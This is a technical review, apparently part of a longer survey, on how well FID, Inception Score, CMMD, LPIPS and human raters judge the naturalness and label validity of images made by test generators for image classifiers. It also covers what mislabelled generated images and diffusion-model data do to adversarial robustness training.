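| Noise made to score well | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about a third of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

For the last row, the researchers started from random pixels. To raise IS, they picked a random class for each image and adjusted the pixels until Inception was confident of that class. To lower FID, they adjusted the pixels until the image's features were close to those of a real photograph. The images still look like noise, but on CIFAR-10 their IS is eight times that of real photographs. As Salimans and colleagues had warned, optimising for IS produced adversarial inputs.

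### Why test suites are especially exposed

Unlike most image generators, test generators often produce adversarial noise. They aim it at the model under test, but it can also affect other networks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD against a separately trained copy of a network, the resulting noise affected the original too. Such noise could also affect Inception and give a poor FID to test images that look untouched, and the tester would wrongly conclude that they look unnatural.

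It isn't clear how often this happens. Alfarra and colleagues attacked Inception directly, so their figures are close to a worst case. The FGSM images that Khan and colleagues scored had an FID of only 0.43 on ImageNet. This suggests much less disturbance, although the two studies may have used different features.

A tester could also add random noise of the same size as the adversarial noise to the seed images and score the results. The two kinds of noise should be about equally visible, so if the adversarial images score much worse, the score probably reflects how the noise affects Inception rather than how the images look.

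### R-FID

Alfarra and colleagues proposed replacing Inception with a copy adversarially trained on ImageNet, and they call the resulting score R-FID. Small changes to an image should alter this network's features less than they alter the original Inception's.

ImageNet photographs attacked at ε = 0.01 had an R-FID of 4.5, using the more robust of its two versions, compared with an FID of about 7,900. The researchers describe this as an improvement of three orders of magnitude, but the two scores have different scales. For example, one set of faces generated by a GAN called StyleGAN2 has an FID of 2.65 and an R-FID of 113.8.

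Comparing R-FID values with one another is safer. The attack at ε = 0.01 gave a lower R-FID than a light blur of ImageNet photographs, which gave 15.5. This ordering seems right. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the attack raised R-FID to 264.6, above the 198.3 for the heaviest random noise tested (standard deviation 0.4). R-FID is thus an improvement for very small changes, but a direct attack at an ordinary budget can still distort it badly.

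The noise images did much worse on R-FID, as they should. Even after the researchers optimised noise specifically to lower R-FID, it scored 340.

They also criticise FID for getting worse under truncation, a StyleGAN2 setting that gives up some variety for cleaner images. Faces made with strong truncation had fewer visible flaws, but their FID was worse, at 21.81 compared with 2.65 without truncation. This criticism is only partly fair, since FID is supposed to get worse when variety falls. The truncated faces also had a worse R-FID, at 119.9 compared with 113.8.

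### Too few images

Even without an attack, FID depends on how many images the tester scores. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for N images the average score is approximately

FID(N) ≈ FID(∞) + K/N

The error arises because FID is a nonlinear function of the estimated mean and covariance, so random errors in those estimates bias FID even though they average out to zero.

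Scoring every generator on the same number of images, N, doesn't solve the problem, because K, the slope of FID against 1/N, differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same design and found that which one had the better FID depended on N. To correct for this, they compute FID at several sizes from 5,000 images upwards, fit a straight line against 1/N, and use the line's value where 1/N is zero.

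A suite of 100 images is far too small to estimate the covariance matrix that FID needs. The matrix computed from 100 images has rank at most 99, while Inception supplies 2,048 features, so the suite appears to have no spread in at least 1,949 directions. If the reference is a large set of other photographs, FID includes the full variance of the reference in those directions.

The same thing happens with two independent features, each with variance 1, and a suite of two images. In feature space the two images lie on a line, so their variance at right angles to it is zero rather than 1. FID is therefore at least 1, even if both images are real.

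Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, gives figures for real images scored against other real images, where an ideal score would be 0:

| Real images per set | FID |
|---|---|
| 512 from ImageNet | 58.6 |
| 2,000 from CIFAR | 24.3 |
| 25,000 from CIFAR | 1.99 |

Between the two CIFAR rows, the number of images rises 12.5-fold and FID falls 12.2-fold, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

Harel-Canada and colleagues reported FIDs of 0.10 and 2.96 for two suites of 100 images. These values are much too low for a comparison with separate photographs on the standard 2,048 features, so each suite was probably compared with its own seed images. If so, the same 100 photographs appear on both sides and most of the sampling error cancels out, so the comparisons between suites may still be valid. A tester needs a different measure to compare 100 test images with separate real ones.

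The Inception Score (IS) of a small sample is too low on average. The IS of N images cannot exceed N, so a suite of 100 images cannot score above 100, although the full ImageNet set scored 250.74. Chong and Forsyth found that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/N and differs between generators.

### Different sets with the same mean and covariance

FID compares only the means and covariances of two sets of image features, so adding more images doesn't help if the sets differ in other ways. As the earlier example with feature values of −1 and +1 showed, FID can be 0 for two distributions with different shapes.

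Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, extended this to two dimensions. They compared a single round cloud of points with a mixture of four clouds. They moved the four clouds steadily apart, shrinking each one to keep the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The mixture stopped resembling the single cloud, but the distance calculated with the FID formula stayed at 0.

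The FID formula is exact only for Gaussian distributions, and Inception features are not Gaussian. Inception learned to sort images into 1,000 classes, so its features should form clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three statistical tests on the features of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected a Gaussian distribution with p-values of practically zero. For other distributions, the formula gives a lower bound on the true distance between the features, so apart from sampling error, the Gaussian assumption can only make two sets of images look more similar than they are.

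Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 noise images until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs. The small sample size contributed to this result, because the adjusted noise could match the reference set's statistics more closely than a fresh sample of photographs did.

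An ordinary test suite is unlikely to match a reference set's covariance by accident, so this flaw probably matters less to testers than the shortage of images.

### Dependence on ImageNet classes

Inception computes its class scores from the FID features in a single linear step, so the features largely describe ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of an image affect FID most. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and in portraits these parts were mostly outside the face, in areas that Inception classified as things like seat belts and bow ties.

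They then tested how far FID could improve without better images. They generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and adjusted a weight for each one to minimise FID. Then they drew 50,000 of these faces, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop of 66.4%, but the selected faces didn't look clearly better. The same distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 4.3%.

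Across five datasets, FID fell by 42% to 72%. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies a different formula to the same features, fell by 87% to 96%. Changing the formula without changing the features therefore doesn't remove the dependence on ImageNet classes.

The same flaw can affect driving images. The position of a lane marking matters for steering, but ImageNet has no class for lane markings. A test generator could move the marking with little effect on FID, or change FID by altering an irrelevant roadside object.

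FID also depends on which version of the Inception network is used. For the same StyleGAN2 model, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. This is another reason not to compare FIDs from different studies.

### Disagreement with human raters

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared the scores with human judgement. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. The researchers considered a model's images more realistic the more often people mistook them for real.

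Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, made the most realistic images on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs. Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results. The exception for CIFAR-10 matters here because many testing studies use that dataset. However, all the images came from generative models, and none were adversarial test inputs.

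Human ratings of realism don't measure variety, so a poor FID could be justified for a model that produces realistic but repetitive images. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement between FID and human ratings. On ImageNet, for example, one GAN had less natural variety than most of the diffusion models but a better FID.

Agreement with raters improved greatly when DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, replaced Inception and the Fréchet formula stayed the same. For any one network, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically. Together with the results for KID, this suggests that the choice of network matters more than the choice of formula, at least for large sets of images.

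### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues changed both. Their score, CMMD, takes image features from CLIP and compares the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y), where k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² )

Here x and x′ are features of two different real images, and y and y′ are features of two different generated ones. The function k measures similarity, and is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, an image is on average as similar to images from the other set as to images from its own, so the expected result is 0.

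For the earlier example with values of −1 and +1, take σ = 1. The average similarity is 0.568 within that set, 0.577 within the bell curve, and 0.551 between the two. MMD² is therefore about 0.04, where FID is 0. With σ = 10, it would be almost 0, because k is then nearly constant over such short distances. (CMMD uses σ = 10 on CLIP features, and the researchers found that changing it did not much affect the overall trends.)

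*Rethinking FID* compared CMMD with human judgement using the text-to-image model Muse and a version of it that was stopped early to make its images worse. Raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons and the early-stopped one in 6.9%. FID (lower is better, as with CMMD) was 18.42 for the early-stopped version and 21.40 for the full model, so it ranked them the wrong way round. CMMD ranked them correctly, with 0.951 for the early-stopped version and 0.721 for the full model. A further test damaged the full model's images by encoding each one as a grid of tokens, replacing about a fifth of the tokens at random, and decoding the result. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD correctly worsened from 0.721 to 1.190.

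This is clear evidence that FID can get an easy comparison wrong. It is weaker evidence that CMMD is reliable in general, because the human comparison covers only one pair of models. The tested distortions also did not include an attack on CLIP. CLIP and DINOv2 are neural networks too, and these results don't show that their features would be unaffected by adversarial noise.

CMMD also needs fewer images than FID. In their tests, FID needed more than 20,000 images to give a reliable value, while CMMD was stable on much smaller sets. The MMD estimate is correct on average at any sample size, but with 100 images it can be too noisy to be useful. In simulations with 100 features and 100 samples, Chen found that a test based on KID, another form of MMD, detected a 5% to 25% reduction in spread less than a quarter of the time.

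### Recent evidence and the case for keeping FID

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show more about how researchers use these scores than about which one best matches human judgement. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), which proposes a faster way to run diffusion models, calls FID ubiquitous and reports CMMD alongside it. *M3-Score* (2026) says FID is still the most often reported score for synthetic medical images. It also points out that CLIP was trained on natural images, so CMMD may suit X-rays poorly, much as Inception does. The main comparisons with human raters still seem to be those from 2023 and 2024.

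Chen proposes a score called ZID, which combines six statistics and comes with a permutation test. The test pools the real and generated images, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. If few shuffles give a score as high as the original, the two sets probably differ. None of 499 shuffles scored that high for the 512 noise images, while about a third did for 512 real photographs.

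A permutation test would suit small test suites, because every shuffle uses the same number of images and so accounts for sample size. The tester would have to compare the suite with separate photographs rather than its own seeds, because shuffling labels freely assumes that the images are not matched pairs of seeds and altered copies. A significant result would still show only that the features differ, which invisible adversarial noise could also cause.

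FID can still be reasonable to use in some settings. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, despite their criticisms, consider it dependable for following a single training run and say that very high values reliably indicate failed training. They also say that images generally look better when developers improve FID by adjusting a model's settings, but they base this on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, not on a controlled experiment. FID is more likely to mislead when comparing models with different designs, because one of them may happen to reproduce ImageNet classes more closely.

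A tester could use FID to compare two blur settings of one generator, given thousands of images for each. In the original experiments by Heusel and colleagues, FID rose steadily with blur and random noise. FID is much less suitable for comparing a generator that blurs images with one that uses PGD, since PGD may alter Inception's features in ways people can't see. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any improvement in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet. For adversarial images, an adversarially trained network would be a sensible addition, since a different training set alone doesn't protect a network from attack.

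## How people judge generated test images

People can judge whether a generated image still shows what its label says, which the Inception Score and FID can't measure. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and showed them images from five test generators.

### What 220 assessors saw

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a seed image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations build images with generative models such as GANs. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, moves their control points, and converts the result back into pixels.

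Each tool made 100 images based on MNIST digits and 100 based on the house numbers in SVHN. All but DeepJanus also made 20 based on ImageNet photographs. DeepJanus made none because Riccio and Tonella found no way to describe such photographs with curves. The MNIST and SVHN images were all supposed to show a 5, and the ImageNet images a pizza, but the model under test had labeled each one as something else.

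For the digits, assessors chose a digit or answered that the image was not a digit of the right kind. For ImageNet, they chose one of four answers: pizza, the class the model had predicted, some other real-world object, or no real-world object. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped any image whose two judges disagreed about its validity, which left 914 of the 1,080. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those that still showed the seed's class.

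| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

People judged 819 of the 914 images (about 90%) valid, but only about 537 (59%) were valid and had also kept their label. The 84% validity figure in the paper's abstract comes from automated validators.

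People judged that the other 282 valid images showed a different class from their seed. The tools had recorded all of these images as errors because the model's answer differed from the seed's label, but the model may often have been right.

The SVHN figures are the least certain. Assessors disagreed on 134 of the 500 SVHN images, and since those were probably the least clear, dropping them makes the rest look better. Only half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers kept their label, which is odd because DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly. SVHN photographs are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread some of them even when they are unaltered. Riccio and Tonella don't report how assessors did on unaltered photographs, which would have shown whether this happened.

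### Why each kind of generator fails

The pixel-changing tools produce invalid images when they change too many pixels too much. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella point out that these tools either don't limit the distance from the seed or limit only each step, so small changes can add up to an invalid image. They recommend limiting the total distance.

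Sinvad and Feature Perturbations rarely ruin an image in this way, but they easily turn it into something else. Sinvad normally uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from that vector. Changing one of the numbers can change a digit's whole shape, and some latent vectors decode to nothing recognisable. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella replaced the VAE with a large GAN, and some of the resulting images were incoherent patchworks of objects. Feature Perturbations keeps its model's internal values within the range seen in training, which probably explains why all its ImageNet images were valid.

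How well DeepJanus works depends on how well its curves describe the data. They suit MNIST, where every digit is a light shape on a black background. On SVHN, they produced black-and-white outlines that lacked the photographs' colours and backgrounds, and people recognised fewer of them.

### Automated validators

Hiring two people per image is expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs meant to detect invalid images automatically. Each uses a VAE trained on the same data as the model under test. The VAE should rebuild images less accurately when they are unlike that data, so the programs reject any image that it rebuilds too poorly.

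SelfOracle fits a curve to the rebuilding errors on ordinary training images and sets its cut-off so that only 0.01% of such images should fail. Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) needs both ordinary training images and images that don't belong to the task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the cut-off that best separates the two sets.

The programs agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. However, a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people on 90% of the 914. The published counts show what the two programs would do as filters:

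| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 256 | 136 |
| Rejected, although people found them valid | 216 | 107 |
| Invalid images caught, out of 95 | 40 | 29 |
| Share valid among accepted images | 92% | 92% |

So filtering with either program would have raised the share of valid images by only about two percentage points, and most of the rejected images would have been valid. The programs caught invalid images only in SVHN, not in MNIST or ImageNet.

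Riccio and Tonella explain that the programs check whether an image's low-level features resemble those in the training data, while people check what the image shows. MNIST digits always have a pure black background, so a VAE trained on them treats a readable digit with faint grey noise as unlike its training data. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost anything, including Sinvad's patchworks.

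Neither program checks labels, and both accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images on which the assessors had agreed, although very few of those images still showed a 5.

### Four generators compared with LPIPS

LPIPS, another automatic check, compares two individual images. It runs both through a classifier, measures how much their features differ at each position in several layers, and combines the differences using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means the features are identical.

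*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses LPIPS to compare the naturalness of images from four tools, including DeepHunter and Sinvad, which were mentioned earlier. The other two are DeepFault, which identifies neurons that seem to contribute to errors and changes the image to activate them, and AdvGAN, which trains a network to produce adversarial noise for any image in a single pass.

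They ran the tools on a LeNet-5 for MNIST, a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each dataset they used ten separate batches of 100 seeds, which are test images that the model had classified correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of seeds from which the tool produced at least one error, and the second is the average LPIPS distance from the seed.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
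|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 0.45 | 72.0% / 0.23 | 34.0% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 0.17 | 90.0% / 0.61 | 42.6% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 0.12 | 83.8% / 0.29 | 32.0% / 0.30 |
| Sinvad | 89.0% / 0.29 | 52.3% / 0.56 | 100% / 0.94 |

Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more errors tend to make less natural images. The MNIST results contradict this, since AdvGAN found the most errors there and also had the lowest LPIPS. The ImageNet results fit better, but partly because of Sinvad's 100%, which is not a real success. Its VAE could not handle large photographs and produced invalid images, some completely black, and the researchers counted the model's answers to these as errors. Sinvad's LPIPS score of 0.94 did reflect the problem.

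DeepHunter found an error for 72% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but the model misclassified only 6% of the generated images. If DeepHunter's LPIPS average covers all generated images, it mostly describes images that the model classified correctly, which a tester looking for errors would not use for retraining.

LPIPS measures how close a generated image is to its seed, not how natural it looks. For example, DeepHunter rotates and shifts images, and a shifted digit can have a high LPIPS distance from its seed but still look like ordinary handwriting. A low distance also doesn't guarantee that the seed's label is still correct for the generated image.

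An image generated from a random latent vector has no seed image to compare it with. A tester could measure its distance to the nearest real image, but a large distance could mean that the image is either new and realistic or meaningless. Testers can still use LPIPS to measure how much such images differ from one another, and for this purpose a higher score is better.

### Searching a latent space

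Generators can also be designed to produce natural images. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) describes one such generator, Sinvad. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, so a search through pixel space easily produces unrealistic images. Sinvad searches through a VAE's latent vectors instead and relies on the decoder to turn each one into a realistic image.

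To find an image that changes the model's answer, it minimises

f(i) = ∞ if the model gives image i the same class as the seed i₀, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

where E is the encoder. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters latent vectors and keeps those with the lowest f. The search therefore looks for the smallest latent change that gives a different answer.

Kang and colleagues checked Sinvad indirectly. They argued that a pixel-based attack can fool a model without changing what the picture shows, but a search confined to realistic images has to make the picture itself ambiguous. If so, Sinvad's images should confuse people as well as models.

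The study used 100 seed images from MNIST and 100 from EMNIST, a similar set of handwritten letters. Each seed was used to make three images, one each with Sinvad, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner. About 300 people per dataset rated, from 1 to 5, how much an image resembled the original class and how much it resembled the wrong one. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so an image rated 5 and 1 scores 1, and an image rated 3 and 3 scores 5. When the unaltered seed and the three generated images were compared, Sinvad's image was the most confusing in 55% of cases for MNIST and 58% for EMNIST.

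Static would also get a high confusion score, because people would rate it 1 for both classes. To check that the images weren't like static, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings together. On MNIST, Sinvad's images averaged 6.12 and real ones 6.24, far above the 2 that static would get. But a clear digit and an ambiguous one can have the same sum. A perfect 7 rated 5 as a 7 and 1 as a 9 gets a total of 6, and so does a shape halfway between the two digits that is rated 3 for each.

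Ambiguous images can be useful for testing. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed some training labels (up to 10%) between two MNIST classes. The rate at which Sinvad could turn one class into the other correlated more strongly with the amount of mixing (0.88) than the ordinary test error did (0.53). But ambiguity is a drawback for retraining, because an image halfway between 7 and 9 has no clear correct label, and Sinvad's goal makes such images likely.

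### Staying close to the average image

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested whether truncation, the StyleGAN2 setting that trades variety for cleaner images, gives better test images. Truncation moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, values don't change. With ψ = 0.6, each value moves 40% of the way to its average, so a value of 7 with an average of 2 becomes 5.

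After truncating an image, they gradually mixed in features of a rival class until the classifier changed its answer. They collected 25 such images for each setting and showed them to two annotators, who did not know which setting had produced them. The annotators answered the question "Is this image a valid example of this class?", where the class was the original one, so a "yes" meant that the image was valid and had kept its label. These are the numbers of images, out of 25, that passed:

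| ψ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 11 | 23 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 25 | 16 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only four images, which could easily be due to chance. Fashion-MNIST had little room to improve. Even at the best setting, a fifth of the MNIST images and about a third of the CIFAR-10 images failed the check.

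As expected, truncation reduced variety, with the average LPIPS distance between pairs of accepted MNIST images dropping from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that lowers ψ for each seed only until the image becomes acceptable. On MNIST, it produced 15 good images from 161 seeds, compared with 20 from 455 seeds at a fixed ψ of 0.6, and had the most variety of any setting (0.252). On CIFAR-10, it was no better than no truncation.

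### Testing where real data are dense

A generator can make realistic images of things that will almost never appear in a model's inputs. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, therefore start from seed images that resemble many others in the dataset. They encode the training images with a VAE and estimate how densely the latent vectors cluster around each candidate seed. They then combine this density with a quick estimate of how easily an attack could fool the model near the seed, and choose the seeds with the highest combined scores.

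A genetic algorithm changes the pixels of each seed image within a fixed limit r. Huang and colleagues choose r so that real images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, which gives 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They use this separation to argue that an altered image keeps its label. The precaution is sensible, but the distance between images in a dataset doesn't prove that every altered image within r keeps its label.

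The search first looks for any change that fools the model. Once most candidates fool it, the search also tries to make the change less visible, usually by reducing the average squared pixel difference from the seed. If too many candidates then stop fooling the model, the search goes back to looking only for changes that fool it.

On MNIST, the chosen seeds came from regions about nine times as dense as those of randomly chosen seeds. Seeds chosen by DeepGini or by distance-based surprise came from regions only about half as dense as those of random seeds. A tester who selects for surprise or uncertainty may therefore get less typical inputs. That can be the right choice, because rare conditions such as thick fog do occur, but it makes typical failures harder to find.

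Huang and colleagues used FID to compare their generated images with the seeds. With random seeds from CIFAR-10, images from their search scored 62.6 and images from PGD scored 96.1, where lower is closer. The difference was similar for photographs of faces. This result follows almost directly from the design, because their search is designed to reduce the distance from the seed and PGD isn't. They also define image quality by such metrics rather than by human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that people would find their images more natural.

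### What wrong labels do to retraining

If a tester adds 1,000 generated images to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and 15% of the generated images no longer show the digit on their label, then 150 images, or about 0.25% of the combined data, are mislabeled. Whether they do any harm depends on which other images they resemble.

Suppose the 150 images look like 3s but carry the label 5. Take a group of images that the network can't tell apart, where a share q carries the label 5 and the rest the label 3. If the network gives the label 5 a probability of p, its average loss on the group is

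−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If the 150 images look like the roughly 6,000 ordinary 3s in the training data, q is about 2.4% and the network still answers 3. But if they show an unusual style of 3 that has only 50 correctly labelled examples, q is 75%, and the network learns to call that style a 5. Test generators look for inputs that the model handles badly, which are often unusual ones, so the second case is a real risk.

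The share of bad examples can also be far higher than 15%. In Riccio and Tonella's results, about 24% of the MNIST images and 69% of the SVHN images were invalid or had changed class. Out of 1,000 such house-number images, about 190 would show no recognisable house number and another 500 would show a digit other than 5. The second group is probably more harmful, because the model will certainly receive other digits, such as 3s, whereas learning to call a blank image a 5 matters little if it never receives one.

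Wrong labels can also distort the evaluation. If 15% of the images used for scoring are mislabelled too, a classifier that gets every image right scores only 85%. A retrained model that scores 90% must misclassify at least a third of the mislabelled images, and the tester would count those errors as extra robustness.

### Measuring the effect of filtering

To find out how much filtering helps, a tester could retrain two copies of a model on equal numbers of images from the same generator. One copy would train on a random selection, and the other only on images whose labels people had confirmed. The tester would then score both on new images with checked labels. If the filtered copy had fewer images to learn from, the effect of filtering would be hard to separate from the effect of training on less data.

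Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Merabishvili and colleagues retrained models on the images they judged. Huang and colleagues did retrain, but they compared whole generation methods rather than filtered and unfiltered images from one method. They drew 10,000 points from their estimate of the data distribution, generated adversarial images around those points with each method, and trained each model for ten more epochs with these images added to the training data. They report that their own method improved robustness more than the others.

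Huang and colleagues' method differs from PGD both in how visible the changes are and in how strongly the images fool the model, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. They also took the scoring images from the same 10,000 points and used only images that the original models had misclassified. This selection inflates the gain, as it does in FuzzInsight. The score also gives more weight to images from dense regions, which their method is designed to test.

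A tester who can't check every image can check a random sample. If two people look at 100 images from a generator and find 15 with the wrong label, the true share is probably within about seven percentage points of 15%. That is precise enough to distinguish DLFuzz on MNIST from Sinvad on SVHN before retraining. If people agree on what an altered image shows, the tester can also give it that label and keep it.

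## Robust training on images from generative models

The test generators described so far search for images that fool a trained model. Developers of robust classifiers instead use generative models to produce millions of ordinary-looking images, add them to the training data, and adversarially perturb both the real and generated images during training. This approach has raised robust accuracy considerably. Researchers have also used it to measure how FID relates to robustness, though the relation is easy to misread.

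### Adding images from a better diffusion model

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. With too little data, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on attacked test images, a problem called robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023; not the team that built RobOT) reports an example. When a network was trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% about a quarter of the way through training and fell to 45.3% by the end.

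Earlier researchers had eased the problem with images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. Wang and colleagues switched to EDM, a newer diffusion model with a better FID, and kept almost the same training procedure. At each step, ten-step PGD alters the images in the batch, real and generated, by up to 8/255 per pixel. The network then minimises a loss called TRADES:

CE( f(x), y ) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

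Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the unaltered image x, and x′ is the attacked version. The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second grows when the attack changes the prediction. β sets the balance between them and was 5 for CIFAR-10. Only the first term uses the label y, so the network is trained to classify x correctly and to give x′ the same prediction as x.

These are the best results against AutoAttack at 8/255. In each cell, the first figure is clean accuracy and the second is robust accuracy.

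| Dataset | Best earlier result with DDPM-type images | With EDM images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.74% / 66.11% | 93.25% / 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.56% / 34.64% | 75.22% / 42.67% |
| SVHN | 94.39% / 61.09% | 95.56% / 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 60.95% / 26.66% | 65.19% / 31.30% |

The comparison is fairest on CIFAR-10, where both networks had the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, and the new one used half as many generated images. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the new networks trained for at least twice as many epochs and had 50 times as many generated images, so the switch to EDM doesn't explain the whole gain. But even with one million generated images and half the epochs of the earlier model, Wang and colleagues reached 38.69% on CIFAR-100.

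They also controlled for the amount of training, which many of the retraining studies did not. An epoch on CIFAR-10 always covers 50,000 images, for example 15,000 real and 35,000 generated, however many the generator has made. The generated images therefore replace repeated views of the real ones and don't add training steps.

With 400 epochs and a smaller network, 100,000 generated images raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 58.9%, and a million raised it to 63.4%. Fifty million raised it only to 64.5%. The network could benefit from more data if it trained for longer, reaching 67.3% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs.

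### How FID relates to robust accuracy

A diffusion model makes better images when it removes noise in more steps, up to a point. To test whether image quality affects robustness, Wang and colleagues generated a million CIFAR-10 images at each of several step counts and trained the same network on each set. They measured image quality by the FID between 50,000 generated images and the original training images. Some sets came from a class-conditional model, which makes images of a requested class, and others came from an unconditional model, whose images a separate classifier labelled.

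| Generated images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| Class-conditional, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class-conditional, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class-conditional, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class-conditional, 40 steps | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Unconditional, 5 steps | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Unconditional, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

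Robust accuracy rises as FID improves, but nearly all of the rise comes between 5 and 10 steps. Beyond 10 steps, the differences are about half a point or less. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the smallest differences may be chance.

Training on a million generated images raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points even though the images were low-quality, with an FID of 35.54. This gain was larger than the gain from 50,000 high-quality images but smaller than that from 100,000.

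FID also ranks some of the sets wrongly. Six unconditional sets had FIDs of about 2.0, better than the 2.48 of the class-conditional set made in 10 steps. But training on any of the six gave lower robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was more than a point lower. The labels are a likely reason, since a classifier had to guess them for the unconditional images and FID doesn't take labels into account.

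The table compares better and worse generated images under the same attack, so it doesn't show whether natural-looking adversarial inputs are better for retraining. The FID measures the quality of the generated images before any attack. PGD then alters them during training, with the same budget for every set, and nobody scored the altered images for naturalness. Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, as one would expect if the better images were better training data in general.

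To test the other claim, researchers would have to use the same starting images and vary the attack. They could train one network on images with natural-looking changes and another on images with unnatural changes that fool the model equally often, then test both networks on new images of each kind.

### Scaling laws that include image quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. One of the formulas they fitted to the results can be written as

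L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + FID)ᵛ / Dᵇ + E · (1 + FID)ᵘ

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that remains however large both become, and it is higher when the FID is worse.

The fitted floor is 0.48 for a perfect FID of 0 and 0.56 for an FID of 1.76. These rounded values imply that u is about 0.15, which would put the floor at roughly 0.66 for an FID of 6.79. Under this formula, generating more images can't fully make up for a mediocre generator.

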